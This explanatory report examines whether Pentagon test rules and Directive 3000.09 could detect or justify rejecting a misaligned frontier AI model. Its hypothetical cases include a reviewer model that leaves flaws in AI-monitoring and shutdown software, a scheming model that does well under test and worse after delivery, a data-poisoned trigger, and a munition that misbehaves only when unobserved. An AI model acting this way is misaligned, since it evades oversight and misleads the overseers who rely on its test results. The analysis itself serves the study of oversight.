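# Whether US defense testing can detect and reject misaligned frontier AI models

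## What defense testing is for and what a misaligned model is

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, tests weapons, vehicles and software before giving them to its forces. Its testers check whether a system does its intended job, and whether it still does so in conditions like those of war. The department now also buys frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly from commercial laboratories. Such a model can be good at its work and still be misaligned, meaning that its goals or dispositions differ from what its developers and users intend. Whether the Pentagon's tests could detect misalignment, and whether an official could reject a model because of it, depends on what the tests measure and what kind of fault misalignment is.

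### How a defense test works

A test starts from a written requirement. For example, an air-to-air missile has a seeker, a sensor in its nose that finds the target and guides the missile towards it. A requirement might be that the seeker lock on to a fighter-sized aircraft 20 kilometres away, in rain, in at least 90 percent of attempts (these figures are illustrative). The measure is the share of attempts that end in a lock, and the threshold is 90 percent. Testers write down the trial conditions beforehand, such as range, weather and type of target, and then run the trials. If the seeker locks on in 46 of 50 attempts, it passes with 92 percent, although with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. The testers report the result and the limits of the trial, and an official who did not run the test decides what happens to the missile.

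Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), the purpose of defense testing is to let the department acquire systems that help its forces accomplish their mission. A test plan must state objectives and metrics, the criteria for entering and leaving each phase, and the decisions the data will support. The instruction was still in use in February 2026, when officials issued the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber testing, under the instruction's authority. Military requirements come from a separate process, which the Pentagon replaced in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Defense Acquisition University, the department's school for its buyers.

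Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system. For example, they might put a missile's seeker on a bench, point it at a heat source and discover that it loses its lock when the mounting vibrates. Operational testing comes later and puts the system in the hands of typical users, such as a squadron's own pilots firing the missile at drones that release flares. The statute, as published on govinfo, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. It defines suitability as the degree to which the unit can keep the system in satisfactory use, which includes reliability, safety,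 maintenance and training.

Verification and validation apply on both sides of that division. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification. Validation checks that the system is, in the words of DAU's *Validation*, "the right solution to the problem". A seeker may pass verification because it detects a heat source of the specified brightness at the specified range, then fail validation because it chases flares that the specification did not cover. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation data" are examples for checking and tuning a model during training.

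Since the 1970s, operational testers have been independent of the people who build the systems. According to the National Academies, after a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, the deputy secretary of defense told the military services to assign these tests to field commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In 1983 Congress added a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee this testing across the department. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the secretary of defense ordered the director's office in May 2025 to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff, and a November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight generally.

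Even at full strength, the testers only advise the people who decide. The Department of Defense bars a major program from moving beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has sent its report to the secretary and to Congress, but the report does not have to be favorable.

### Testing a system that learned from data

For a physical system, testers can usually describe a performance envelope, the range of conditions within which it works as required. An aircraft's envelope might consist of a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the permissible weather. The system's behavior changes smoothly within the envelope, except where testers can predict from physics that it won't, such as near the speed of sound. Testers can therefore try a limited number of points and infer what happens between them.

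That inference is much weaker for machine learning, where a model learns its own procedure from many examples. A small change in input can produce a very different output, and usually no theory predicts where these jumps will occur. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standard statistical test designs tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. It advises measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance and having testers actively search for failures between the planned test points.

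The measures are still counts of right and wrong answers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, lists accuracy, precision and recall as examples. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 pieces of software, 100 of which contain a security flaw, and flags 90, 81 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 81/90, or 90 percent. Its recall, the share of the real flaws that it finds, is 81/100, or 81 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 judgments that are right, is 97.2 percent, because it also passed 891 sound pieces. Testers must keep an independent set of test data hidden from developers so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

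Frontier models fall outside this manual. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and excluded generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. In its guidebook, the department described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". Such testing is difficult partly because people use these models for tasks nobody trained them to do, so a tester may have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for as well as how well it does a given one. A requirement written for one job, like the seeker's, covers little of this testing.

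### Four models with the same score

If the recall threshold in the software example is 80 percent, the model passes even though it missed 19 flaws. The score does not show why the model missed them, and four quite different models could have produced the same score.

An incapable model cannot do part of the job. All 19 flaws it missed might be in software written in an old programming language that barely appeared in its training data. Testers will see the problem once they sort the missed flaws by language, and users can then avoid using the model on such software or have it trained further.

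An erratic model can do the job but makes random errors. It misses flaws in every kind of software, and on a second run it misses different ones. If each run has a 0.19 probability of missing a given flaw, and the runs are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04. Repetition is less dependable with real models, because their errors often do not follow a predictable statistical distribution, but checking the work more than once is still the remedy for random errors.

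A tampered model makes errors because an enemy altered it. For example, someone might have slipped examples into the training data that teach the model to approve flawed software whenever a particular comment appears in it. Defense testers call this attack data poisoning, and the Department of Defense requires them to include it when they test how well a system survives attack.

A misaligned model here means a competent model that nobody has sabotaged but that is disposed to act against its users' intent in some circumstances. Suppose all 19 flaws are in software for monitoring AI systems or shutting them down, and the model finds flaws of exactly the same kind in all other software. Its developer wanted a thorough reviewer, but training produced one that leaves flaws in this class of software.

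The tampered model and the misaligned model are hard to tell apart from outside because each works well until a certain circumstance arises. An adversary chose the comment that triggers the tampered model, so an investigator can ask who had access to the training data, and a secure supply chain gives some protection. But nobody chose the misaligned reviewer's behavior, so even a flawless security record at the laboratory would not be evidence that the model is free of it.

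### Disposition, scheming and evaluation awareness

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, including circumstances that have not yet occurred. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Similarly, the reviewer is disposed to pass over flaws in monitoring software even on a day when it reviews only payroll programs. Calling this disposition a goal adds only that the model's behavior tends toward some outcome across many different situations. Neither word implies that the model is conscious.

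The difficulty for testing can be put in a formula. Write p(c) for the probability that the model acts as intended in circumstance c. A test estimates a weighted average,

Σ w(c) × p(c),

where w(c) is the share of trials that the testers run in circumstance c. A disposition corresponds to the whole function p, including its values where w is zero. If p(c) is 1 in every circumstance that the trials include and 0 in one that they leave out, the expected score is perfect, and running ten times as many trials of the same sort leaves it perfect. The missile seeker poses this problem too, as the flares showed. But the testers of a seeker have physics and past wars to tell them which circumstances to include, and the seeker does not change its behavior because a test is under way.

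Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Experimenters have found this ability in current frontier models. It does not imply bad aims, since a well-aligned model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial. But it means a model's behavior can depend on whether it is being tested, and testers cannot vary that condition in an ordinary trial.

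Scheming is hiding one's aims from overseers to pursue them later or elsewhere. A model can be misaligned without scheming. For example, a reviewer might skip monitoring software but admit it when asked, so a tester who asked would soon find out. A scheming reviewer would report all 100 flaws in the acceptance trial and start leaving some out after delivery. Its recall in the trial would be 100 percent, compared with 81 percent for the incapable model and the erratic model, so a buyer who relied on that score would prefer it.

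Defense testers use the term "reward hacking" for a problem similar to misalignment. The Department of Defense defines it as a model exploiting an imperfection in its training setup and learning behavior that earns high rewards in training "but is not effective in actual operations". The guidebook makes detecting it a key task of developmental testing for models trained by reinforcement learning. In both reward hacking and misalignment, training has rewarded something other than what the developer wanted. Operational testers have a fair chance of seeing reward hacking because, by definition, it makes a model perform poorly in the field, but a misaligned model may perform very well there for a long time.

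The Department of Defense also wants AI systems to be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior. This ability is useful against any of the four models, but only after the behavior has appeared and someone has recognized it as unintended, which a scheming model would work to prevent.

### Detecting and refusing

Whether the Pentagon's tests could detect a misaligned model is a separate question from whether a finding of misalignment could justify refusing the model. The tests could detect misalignment if they would produce some observation that is more likely when a model is misaligned than when it is sound. Whether a finding could justify refusal depends on who has the authority to refuse a model, whether the rules count a disposition as a ground for refusal, and how strong the evidence would have to be.

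Testing may detect a misaligned model without giving officials grounds to reject it. If a seeker locks on in 70 percent of attempts and the requirement is 90 percent, the test result both identifies the fault and justifies refusal. But a misaligned model might meet every threshold in its requirements even after an investigator has shown convincingly that it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that no one is observing it. The official in charge would then have a troubling report but no failed requirement to cite. Conversely, an official with full power to refuse a misaligned model may receive only good scores.

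The Pentagon has three bodies of practice that bear on these questions, and it built each for a different purpose. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, was issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Department of Defense says in the guidebook that the directive's special reviews exist to ensure that autonomous weapons avoid unintended engagements and loss of effective control, and that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

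The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues the department's AI testing guidance and its responsible-AI tools. According to CDAO's briefing slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, this work is meant to give commanders, buyers and others "justified confidence" that AI systems meet requirements and support the mission through ethical action. The testing guidance that CDAO (2024) announced covers the model and its data, its connections to other systems and its human users, and its performance in realistic operations.

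The department set up Task Force Lima within the same office in August 2023 to work out where the armed forces could use generative AI and how they could do so responsibly.

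## Which systems the autonomous-weapons directive reviews

Directive 3000.09 gives a few senior officials the power to stop a weapon, but only if the weapon counts as autonomous and fits none of several exceptions. Most uses of a frontier model never reach these officials for review. The latest public version of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that carry out some or all of an attack by themselves. It aims to minimize unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

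### Three kinds of weapon system

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting a target means identifying the particular thing, or group of things, to attack. The definition depends on nothing else about the weapon, including whether it uses AI. A gun turret that fires at anything warm is therefore autonomous, even if its software is very simple. A cruise missile may steer itself around hills for an hour, but it doesn't meet the definition if a person chose its target before launch.

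An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. For example, a ship's defensive gun might track incoming missiles, choose which ones to target, and fire by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers and users intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize them, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count.

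This boundary can be hard to find in practice. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is debatable whether a person or the drones selected those targets.

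The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but the word "intend" makes the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depend on how people plan to use them. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its operator reportedly still makes the final decision to attack, so in practice it serves as a semi-autonomous weapon. Sorting weapons by intended use may be sensible when their software does what its designers expect, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the software is misaligned.

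### Exclusions and exceptions

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, including its testing requirements, does not apply to unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. These last three exclusions cover nearly everything a frontier model does for the armed forces today, such as writing code, summarizing intelligence or planning the movement of supplies.

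An unarmed platform can be armed later. According to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, critics complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The directive's 2023 version partly addresses this complaint, because an autonomous weapon now needs approval even if it was made by modifying an older, non-autonomous weapon.

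Other weapons remain under the directive but do not need the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if its designers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against a sudden or massed attack and selects only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. A similar exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, are also exempt. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and acquisition.

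The military service or agency that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. If it concludes that an exception applies, department guidance should require it to record that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. A working group will advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service asks. Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive does not assign any official to look for weapons that a service should have submitted but did not.

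### Approval, refusal and waiver

A weapon that needs the senior review needs it twice. The reviewers consider the design before formal development, when a major program begins full engineering work, and the finished weapon before fielding, which means making it available for real operations. A prototype counts as fielded if troops use it operationally.

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Any of the three reviewers can block the weapon by withholding approval. CDAO and DOT&E, the offices that know the most about AI testing and operational testing respectively, have representatives on the working group that supports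 the reviewers but no vote.

The reviewers work through a list of conditions, including adequate human judgment over the use of force, measures against failure and a legal review. If the review does not end in approval, the directive's flow chart reads "Do not develop or field the system." Pentagon officials can therefore refuse an autonomous weapon under the directive, and those who want the weapon must obtain approval. Any refusal would be a judgment about one case. An official told Breaking Defense when the department released the new text that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

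Since 2023, a changed version of an approved weapon has needed a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers considered, so that it falls outside what they approved. This rule could matter a great deal for a weapon that contains a frontier model, because the developer might replace the model several times a year.

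However, the directive does not say how to measure a substantial difference. Suppose a new model has the same types of inputs and outputs as the old one and scores two points higher on every test. The program's managers could reasonably call this a routine upgrade. But the model's dispositions might have changed, and whether to hold a new review is decided before anyone has investigated that.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who serve as reviewers. Human Rights Watch considers this a significant loophole. The waiver covers the approvals and the conditions attached to them, but not the directive's testing requirements, which are in a separate section. The one-sentence provision does not define urgent need, set a time limit or require notice to Congress.

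### Four systems in the flow chart

Under the flow chart, a proposed weapon goes through ordinary acquisition if it meets any of four conditions: it is covered by an earlier approval or intended only for semi-autonomous use; it defends a base or crewed platform against equipment under an operator's supervision; it defends uncrewed vehicles against equipment under an operator's supervision; or it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. A weapon that meets none of them goes to the senior review. Of the four hypothetical systems that follow, only the munition reaches that review.

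The munition is a small drone that circles over a 10-by-10-kilometre area and dives onto any armored vehicle it recognizes. No earlier approval covers it. It is not semi-autonomous, because "any armored vehicle" is a general class and no operator chose the particular vehicle. It does not defend anything, and it is lethal. None of the four exemptions applies, so the three officials must approve the munition before formal development and again before the army can use it.

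The target ranker is a language model that reads sensor reports and ranks 40 enemy vehicles by importance. An officer chooses from the list, and an artillery unit fires. If the model is part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to point out and prioritize targets as long as an operator still makes the decision. The answer to the flow chart's first question is then "yes", and no senior review takes place. If the model is instead a planning tool on a headquarters computer, it may not be part of a weapon system, in which case even the directive's testing requirements do not apply. Just Security found it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders fit in the department's scheme.

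A misaligned ranker could do harm even while the officer makes every decision. If it put a certain kind of target near the bottom of every list, the officer would rarely choose that kind. If engineers connected the list directly to the guns, which then fired on the top five vehicles without anyone choosing them, the combined system would become an autonomous weapon and need the senior review, even though the model had not changed.

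The cyber agent breaks into an enemy's air-defense network, decides which computers to attack and shuts down the radars they control. In the ordinary sense of the words, it selects and engages targets much as the munition does. But the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the flow chart does not apply to the agent, however much damage it could cause.

The office chatbot, which drafts emails and summarizes documents, is also outside the directive because it is not a weapon. But a laboratory could supply the same model for the chatbot, the target ranker, the cyber agent, and the munition. The senior review applies to a weapon and its intended use, so the reviewers would see the model only in the munition. If they found something troubling there and refused the munition, the directive would not require anyone to withdraw the model from its other uses.

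### What is known of the review in use

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* recounts that in March 2019, more than six years after the department issued the original directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. The same year, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* offered the explanation, quoted by Human Rights Watch, that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. That may be the full explanation, but the exceptions may also have been broad enough to cover every weapon the services wanted. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 text, has said that the department had worked with autonomous weapons for decades, and gave the Phalanx, a defensive gun system, as an example. Such a weapon can qualify for an exception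 if an operator supervises it.

After reissuing the directive in January 2023, the department stopped answering the question. That month an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, and officials repeatedly gave DefenseScoop the same answer over the following months. In August 2023 one of the department's autonomy experts said that the process had started and that people were applying the new text's standards, but that the details were classified.

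The department has remained largely silent. In July 2026 Just Security said it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no direct statement from the department that it had not. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons the officials have reviewed, or whether they have ever refused one. Without a published refusal, outsiders also cannot tell what evidence would be enough to justify one, or whether evidence about a model's dispositions would qualify.

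### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It also revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department must then review the directive every year to keep up with changes in AI capabilities.

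A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of such a quick rewrite. He asked how the department would limit those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or restricted commanders' and operators' judgment over the use of force. Gallego also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents, for example to get a host country to expel American forces. Just Security called for a limited update to clarify how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group and how the directive applies to AI agents that help with decisions before anyone aims a weapon.

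As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department does not appear to have published a replacement, though it may have completed one without releasing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version, so it is the best available guide to what the reviewers do.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on a 30 November memo that sets the schedule for a new command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. The command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The number of weapons that might need the senior review is therefore likely to grow while its rules are unsettled.

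### The proposals in Congress

The department can rewrite the directive, which is its own policy. Some members of Congress want to put the review into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would extend the review from autonomous weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee respectively, introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, three days after Trump signed the memorandum.

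Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify each system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would be consulted only before fielding, and the other two under secretaries would lose their role in the decision. Each stage would require one approval instead of the current three, so only the under secretary for research and engineering could block a system alone.

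In other respects the bill is stricter than the directive. Each verification would expire after three years, though it would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the system. Systems exempted from the directive's review would need the bill's review unless one of its own exceptions applied. The waiver would cover only one requirement, the updated legal review before fielding.

It is unclear how far the bill would extend the review, because Coons and Reed did not define an artificial intelligence capability. They also kept most of the directive's exclusions, including the one for systems that are not weapon systems. But they introduced the whole list as "categories of autonomous weapon systems", so a chatbot could not fall under both the list and that exclusion.

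The exclusion can be read as removing all non-weapon AI from the bill, which would undo most of the extension, or as applying only to weapons, which would leave chatbots subject to review. The bill's risk levels support the second reading. An AI capability falls into the higher level if it uses data protected by privacy law, which would be an odd criterion if the bill covered only weapons. But several conditions for approval concern targets and engagements, and an official could not sensibly apply them to a chatbot. The four imaginary systems would be treated as follows.

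| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive | Review under the Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks its own targets | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that ranks targets | No | Probably, if it is part of a weapon system; otherwise unclear |
| Cyber agent | No | No, if officials reasonably judge it non-lethal |
| Office chatbot | No | Unclear |

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons-Reed bill, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and require weapons to record the data and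 logic behind their choice of targets.

The committee added an incident repository, which is not in the Coons-Reed bill, to track system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could help reveal a misaligned model that had passed its tests. A single unit might dismiss one strange recommendation as an error, but an analyst who saw 30 similar reports from different units might notice a pattern. However, the repository would contain only behavior that somebody had noticed and reported, and it would collect most of its evidence after systems were fielded.

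The draft also makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that covered systems work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the act, approved on 5 June, is less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the details to the department.

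The two chambers had to agree on one text, and they do not seem to have done so by late autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was still lobbying both committees on 6 October in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of a separate spending bill, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. No final text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the wider review or the incident repository will become law.

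## What the directive requires tests to show

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, including those exempt from the senior review. A language model that ranks targets inside a weapon system must therefore go through the tests, even if the senior reviewers never see it. Section 3 lists what the tests must cover. Section 4 lists what the reviewers must verify when a weapon does reach them. Before formal development, they must verify mostly designs and plans, and before fielding, mostly demonstrated results.

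The tests are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works and seldom fails. The U.S. Department of Defense does not quantify that confidence, so the standard depends heavily on what kind of evidence would satisfy each requirement.

Suppose the munition described earlier, which circles over an area and dives onto armored vehicles, earned points in training for every hit its impact sensor registered. Reviewers watching its video link deducted points for hits on the wrong targets, but they deducted nothing when the link was down. The munition learned to dive at doubtful shapes, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin, only when the link is down.

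### Functioning as anticipated

The directive requires weapons to function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Testers can meet this requirement with field trials in which a team plays the enemy, jams radios, puts out decoys and changes its tactics as it learns. The testers then compare what the weapon did with what they expected.

Such a trial might expose the munition. If the team jams the video link while a tractor is in the area, the munition will hit the tractor and the testers will find the wreck. The clause can therefore reveal a hidden disposition when an enemy countermeasure happens to create the circumstance that triggers it. But jamming on the range would not reveal the problem if the munition behaved badly only when its coordinates lay outside any American test range.

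The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Testers can check the area limit by flying the munition up to the boundary. If a separate, simple program enforces the limit by cutting the motor, the munition can do damage only within its 100 square kilometres, whatever the model is disposed to do. If the model itself has to keep the munition inside, a trial shows only that it did so in that trial.

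### Emergent behavior and robustness

Section 3 calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive doesn't define the term, but DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines emergent behaviors as unexpected behaviors that nobody programmed and that arise from a system's dynamics. For example, two munitions that are each built to avoid collisions might circle one another until they run out of fuel. The habit of diving at tractors also roughly fits this definition.

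This is probably the most useful clause for an official who wants to look for misalignment. It would justify a deliberate search, in which engineers build scenarios where the model appears to be unobserved and see what it does, but it does not require one. A short account of the odd events in ordinary trials could also satisfy the clause, because it sets no method, amount of effort or passing result.

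Testers must also verify that any AI in the weapon "is robust according to design requirements". They might add fog, camouflage or corrupted sensor data and check that the model still meets its specification. Such tests reveal little about the model's aims, since a munition that attacks tractors whenever the link is down may do so just as reliably in fog. The clause would help if the program had required the munition to choose the same targets whether the link is up or down, but someone would have to suspect that the link mattered before writing that requirement.

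Choosing what to measure is hard even for well-behaved systems. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. The Pentagon's developmental testing office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

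### Whether misalignment counts as a failure

Much of the directive concerns minimizing "failures", so it matters whether a misaligned act counts as a failure. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The directive is also meant to minimize unintended engagements, which are attacks on the wrong targets. These include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

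There is a good case that the directive's definition of failure covers misalignment. The words "as intended" refer to what people wanted, so a munition can fail even if it meets its specification. The directive's list of causes is open-ended and includes coding errors and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, both of which can lie hidden in a weapon long before a battle. Officials must also minimize the probability of failures, so they have to consider failures that have not happened yet, such as one that a corroded wire in a missile could cause.

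A weapon doesn't perform as intended if its commander can't get the intended behavior out of it when the link is down. One could object that a misaligned munition is able to perform as intended even if it doesn't, but that seems too literal.

A more serious objection is that the definition describes conduct, and the directive sets no measure for a tendency toward it. Engineers can estimate how often corroded wires break. To do the same for a tendency, they need to know both how often the trigger will arise and how often the model will then misbehave. Suppose an investigator stages 100 encounters with doubtful vehicles while the link is down, and the munition dives in 30 of them. If 5 percent of real flights will involve such an encounter, the expected rate of these dives is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent of flights. Officials can discuss whether that rate is acceptable. But if the trigger is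 the model's conclusion that nobody can check its work, no one knows how often that will occur, and investigators cannot convert the 30 percent into a rate for the field.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous performance. The under secretary could supply part of what is missing by including a threshold for behavior in staged scenarios that appear to be unobserved. This would not require any change to the directive.

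The directive also defines minimizing failure narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. This covers the attack on the tractor. It does not clearly cover a munition that fails to attack one kind of vehicle without any warning, since no force reaches an unintended target.

The target ranker fits even less well. If the model moves a less important vehicle to the top of the list and an officer orders an attack on it, the officer intended to hit that vehicle. The attack may therefore not count as an unintended engagement, even though the model influenced the officer's intention.

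### Operating states and retesting

The directive requires further testing when a weapon's software changes after its initial operational test. Testers must look for new "operating states", meaning values of "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". They must also consider changes to the state transition matrix, a table showing which states can lead to which others. A simplified matrix for the munition might look like this.

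| From | To searching | To tracking | To diving | To aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Diving | No | No | – | Yes |
| Aborted | No | No | No | – |

There are only 12 transitions between the four states, so testers can try all of them, including the ones that should be impossible. If an update lets the munition pull out of a dive and search again, one "No" in the third row becomes a "Yes", and DOT&E may require a new operational test of the whole system. If an update adds a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground, that state needs its own tests.

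This approach suits a missile because its designers built it around a few distinct states, which determine most of its important behavior. A language model's behavior depends on its entire input. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible ten-token inputs, and real inputs may be many thousands of tokens long.

Engineers could treat each input as a separate state, but then they could never test more than a tiny fraction of the states. Or they could treat the modes of the surrounding software as the states, such as waiting for a request, writing an answer and calling another program. That gives a small matrix, but replacing the model with a different one might not change any of its entries.

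The directive requires appropriate testing of any further changes, even if the matrix stays the same. The stated purpose is to ensure that the changes have not degraded "critical safety features". If the abort command still works and the boundary still holds, a new model can pass this check even if its dispositions are worse than the old model's.

Much of the retesting also happens only "as directed by the DOT&E", and that office may know little about many programs. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a June 2026 GAO report on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for fielding new systems. As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route. The directive's tests also apply to weapons outside the list, but the office is less likely to notice when one of them needs a new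 test.

### Reprogramming and monitoring

Tests must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before the weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must also verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviors found during operations. To show this, a developer might receive 500 pictures of a new kind of camouflage, retrain the munition's model and return it within two days (these figures are also illustrative). Testers would then check that the model recognizes the camouflaged vehicles.

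The clause is sensible for a fault that someone has already seen, but it doesn't help testers find one. It also assumes that the developer can remove the fault, which may be much harder for a disposition than for a gap in knowledge. If engineers retrain the munition on tractors filmed with the link down, it may learn to leave all doubtful vehicles alone, or only to leave tractors alone and continue to attack buses. Its score on tractors would be the same either way. Retraining can also create new dispositions. If the weapon contains a commercial frontier model, the Pentagon may have to wait for the laboratory to change it.

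Monitoring after fielding has a similar limitation. The directive requires it to identify when changes to a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing, and Section 4 adds changes in data inputs and in use. Monitors might notice that the munition now flies over snow, when all its test flights were over desert. But if the munition already had its bad disposition when it arrived, the model has not changed, and there may be nothing to alert the monitors until it acts. Records of actual attacks would be more useful. If someone identified what each munition hit, analysts could compare flights with and without a working link and could find that wrong targets were more common without one.

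### Rating software before it fails

The directive requires system safety work that follows the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as Military Standard 882E. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as active. The standard comes closer than the directive's own clauses to addressing faults that nobody has observed.

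A hazard is "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. A disposition to attack tractors when the link is down is a hazard even if no tractor has been hit, so a safety engineer could enter it in the program's hazard records as soon as an investigator found it.

For most equipment, engineers rate a hazard by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. The Department of Defense considers this inadequate for software, because the probability that a single software function will fail is very hard to determine and can't be estimated from past data. Engineers instead combine severity with how much control the software has. The 2012 text assigns each combination an index from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding.

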